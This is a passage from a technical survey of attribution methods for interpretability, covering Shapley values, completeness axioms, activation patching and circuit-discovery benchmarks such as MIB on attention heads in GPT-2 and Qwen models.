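Ablation moves a component all the way from clean to corrupted, so it is not a small change near the input. For f and g, the share of 1 forecasts the ablation exactly, since the bump in between has no effect on either end. The proof therefore doesn't carry over directly, but interactions between components create a similar problem. Consider

v = x₁x₂ + c(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂).

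The bracket equals 1 when exactly one head is clean and 0 otherwise. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each head a zero share of the bracket, so each head's share of v is 1/2 for every c. But removing either head lowers v by 1 − c, which can be any number. Setting c = 0 gives the dependent heads, and c = 1 gives the redundant ones.

With more components, the shares leave even more undetermined. Ten heads have ten shares but 1,023 joint effects, one for each non-empty set.

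A more important difference, in practice, is that the theorem is about someone who has only the shares, whereas a patching researcher also has the model and can test removing any set of components with one forward pass per prompt. For input features, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it.

Scores are still useful for deciding which sets to test. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which is too many to try. The scores only have to lead to good candidates, so they don't need to sum to any particular total.

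### The dispute over completeness

Some interpretability researchers doubt that any sensible method can satisfy completeness, and they see no need for it. Others reply that numbers without a fixed total aren't really shares, because if a head scores 0.3, a reader needs to know what the 0.3 is a part of.

A local version of the dummy axiom would require a component's share to be zero whenever removing it from the clean run doesn't change the output. This would stop shares from wrongly suggesting that an ablation will have an effect, but it can conflict with completeness. For two redundant heads with output min(1, x₁ + x₂), it gives both heads a share of zero, while completeness requires their shares to sum to 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise warn that naive local versions of the axiom lead to contradictions.

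They also prove that completeness without a baseline is contradictory. For example, if the output is always 5, no component affects it, so the dummy axiom makes every share zero, but completeness requires the shares to sum to 5. Patching avoids this contradiction because the corrupted run serves as a baseline.

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, object that completeness undervalues components with negative interactions. Their example has eight components that are each present (1) or absent (0):

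v = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Component 8 adds 7 alone and component 4 adds only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25, which Chang and colleagues call counterintuitive. These values do correctly rank the two by how much the total falls when each is removed from the full set. Removing component 8 lowers the total by only 1, because three others can still supply 6, while removing component 4 lowers it by 3.

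Their alternative, aggregated positive interactions, adds a component's single effect to its average interactions with the others but counts every negative interaction as zero. Component 8 then scores 7, and component 4 scores 4. The scores of all eight components sum to 32, although the joint effect is only 11, so no percentage based on them would make sense.

The method has two other drawbacks for patching. First, its scores aren't additive. With full patches, min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁x₂ sum to x₁ + x₂, for which each head scores 1. But each head scores 1 for the first function and 1/2 for the second, which adds up to 3/2. Second, the scores depend on the direction of patching. Redundant heads score 1 each and dependent heads 1/2 each when patching starts from the corrupted run, and these scores swap when it starts from the clean run. Shapley values are the same in both directions.

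Chang and colleagues tested the method on image patches and on words in film reviews. It concentrated scores on fewer inputs, with 30% lower complexity on average. But an estimator of ordinary Shapley values sometimes did better in their tests of adding and removing image patches.

### Scores designed for ranking

Another response is to choose axioms that suit the scores' intended use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, want rankings that put the most helpful players first. They add players in ranked order and sum the value of v after each addition, a total they call the inclusion AUC. In the example with heads worth 10 and 4, the order 1, 2, 3 scores 10 + 10 + 14 = 34, and the best order, 1, 3, 2, scores 10 + 14 + 14 = 38.

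Li and colleagues prove that Shapley values are unreliable for this purpose when there are three or more players, because v can change in ways that make a different order best but leave every Shapley value the same. They attribute this to linearity, which allows large parts of v to have no effect on the shares, as with the term multiplied by c above.

They also construct two four-player games for which ranking by Shapley values gives the best possible order. For the sum of the two games, the same method gives the worst possible order. An average over prompts is a sum of this kind, so ranking by Shapley values can work well on each prompt but fail on the average.

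Their own scores come from approximating v by a constant plus one number for each player in the coalition, chosen to minimise the p-norm of the errors over all coalitions. A larger p puts more weight on the largest errors. With p = 2, this gives the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's added effect over all coalitions with equal weight. With three or more players, the scores for every other p they recommend violate additivity. All of these scores satisfy symmetry and the dummy axiom but not completeness.

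The tests used 12 datasets, with the input features of small decision-tree models as players. Non-additive scores had the highest average inclusion AUC on ten datasets, and scores with p = 5 beat all the additive scores, including Shapley values, on eight. Many of the margins were small, and no single method was best on every dataset.

Li and colleagues have not tested the scores on attention heads. The scores also do not solve the problem of redundant heads. They satisfy symmetry, so they give 5, 5 and 4 in the three-head example, as Shapley values do.

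### How circuits chosen by score perform

*MIB* compares methods by the circuits that their scores select. For each circuit, the benchmark corrupts everything outside it and measures the normalised logit difference that remains, which is 1 for the full model. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges.

Two numbers summarise the resulting curve. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so circuits that do the task well score higher, even if they outperform the model. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so circuits that match the model closely score lower, and 0 is best. The table gives some CMD results. The ARC task consists of school science questions.

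| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching one edge at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
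| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

In Qwen-2.5, attribution patching selects much better circuits than exact patching, although it only estimates the single-edge effects that exact patching measures. *MIB* offers two possible reasons. It used fewer examples for exact patching because that method is so slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

Averaging gradients along a line often helps. Interpolating each layer is closer to complete than interpolating only the input, but again has no consistent advantage. It does slightly better on some tasks and much worse on ARC Easy. The comparison does not include Shapley values, so it can't show whether averaging over patching orders would select better circuits.

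Some newer methods try to account directly for the effect of removing components together. GIM, presented in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), changes the gradient through attention to approximate the effects of joint ablation. Its poor estimates of the effects of single components, mentioned earlier, are therefore weak evidence that it is bad at finding circuits.

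Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use attribution patching, which takes little compute, only to shortlist edges, and then learn which of the remaining edges to prune. They report that this is 46% faster than the baseline algorithms with no loss of faithfulness. In the IOI task, their method keeps S-inhibition heads that attribution patching removes when the circuit has to be very small. Yet according to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching finds 95% of the 20 heads with the largest single effects in the same task. So a method can reproduce single effects well and still discard heads that work through others.

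### Learning an order instead of dividing credit

Matryoshka attribution avoids shares and trains a ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give every component a score, initially zero, and repeat the following steps:

1. Choose a random budget k and a pair of prompts.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k, with higher scores getting larger weights.
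3. Run the model with each component's output blended between its normal value and its corrupted one, according to its weight.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the scores so that the model does better on the task.

Because k varies, training favours a ranking that works for circuits of many sizes. At the first step all the weights are equal, so the blended activations lie on a straight line between the corrupted and clean activations. Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, the first update produces a centred and weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates depend on which components already rank highly, which is not true of any fixed formula for shares.

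They also give two reasons why the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply. Completeness has no meaning for this method because adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. The method also optimises the task directly.

The method leads *MIB*'s official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the full model has a faithfulness of 1, so these circuits on average favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. If the leaderboard score is CPR, the paper's main measure, the average CMD must be at least about 4.6, which is far worse than for random circuits. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components such as negative name movers. A researcher who wants to explain what the model does would need a loss that rewards matching the model's output.

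Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others, and because large circuits dominate the area. They add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit favours the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight.

### Scores that agree with one another

Removing high-scoring components does not always hurt performance. Li and Subramani zeroed the neurons that appeared in at least half of the circuits for individual IOI prompts, and the models' accuracy on the task did not change. This may be because so few neurons recur across prompts. Accuracy can also stay the same while the logit difference shrinks.

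Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared linear, integrated and Shapley-style scores. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and scored the features by their influence on the probe. Then they increased each feature inside the language model and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful".

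The three methods' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the sizes of the measured effects (0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients, 0.20 for gradient times input). None of the methods reliably predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative.

Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions act on the language model. A feature can help the probe recognise sentiment without affecting which word the model predicts next.

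Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are accurate. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for smooth functions, every method that satisfies the completeness, linearity and dummy axioms gives gradient times change plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the function's curvature limits that remainder. Such methods can therefore agree because they share axioms, even when they all mispredict the effect of an intervention.

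Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the scores identified the affected features fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, probably because a feature that is no longer active is close to its usual value on the reference sentences, so there is little difference to attribute.
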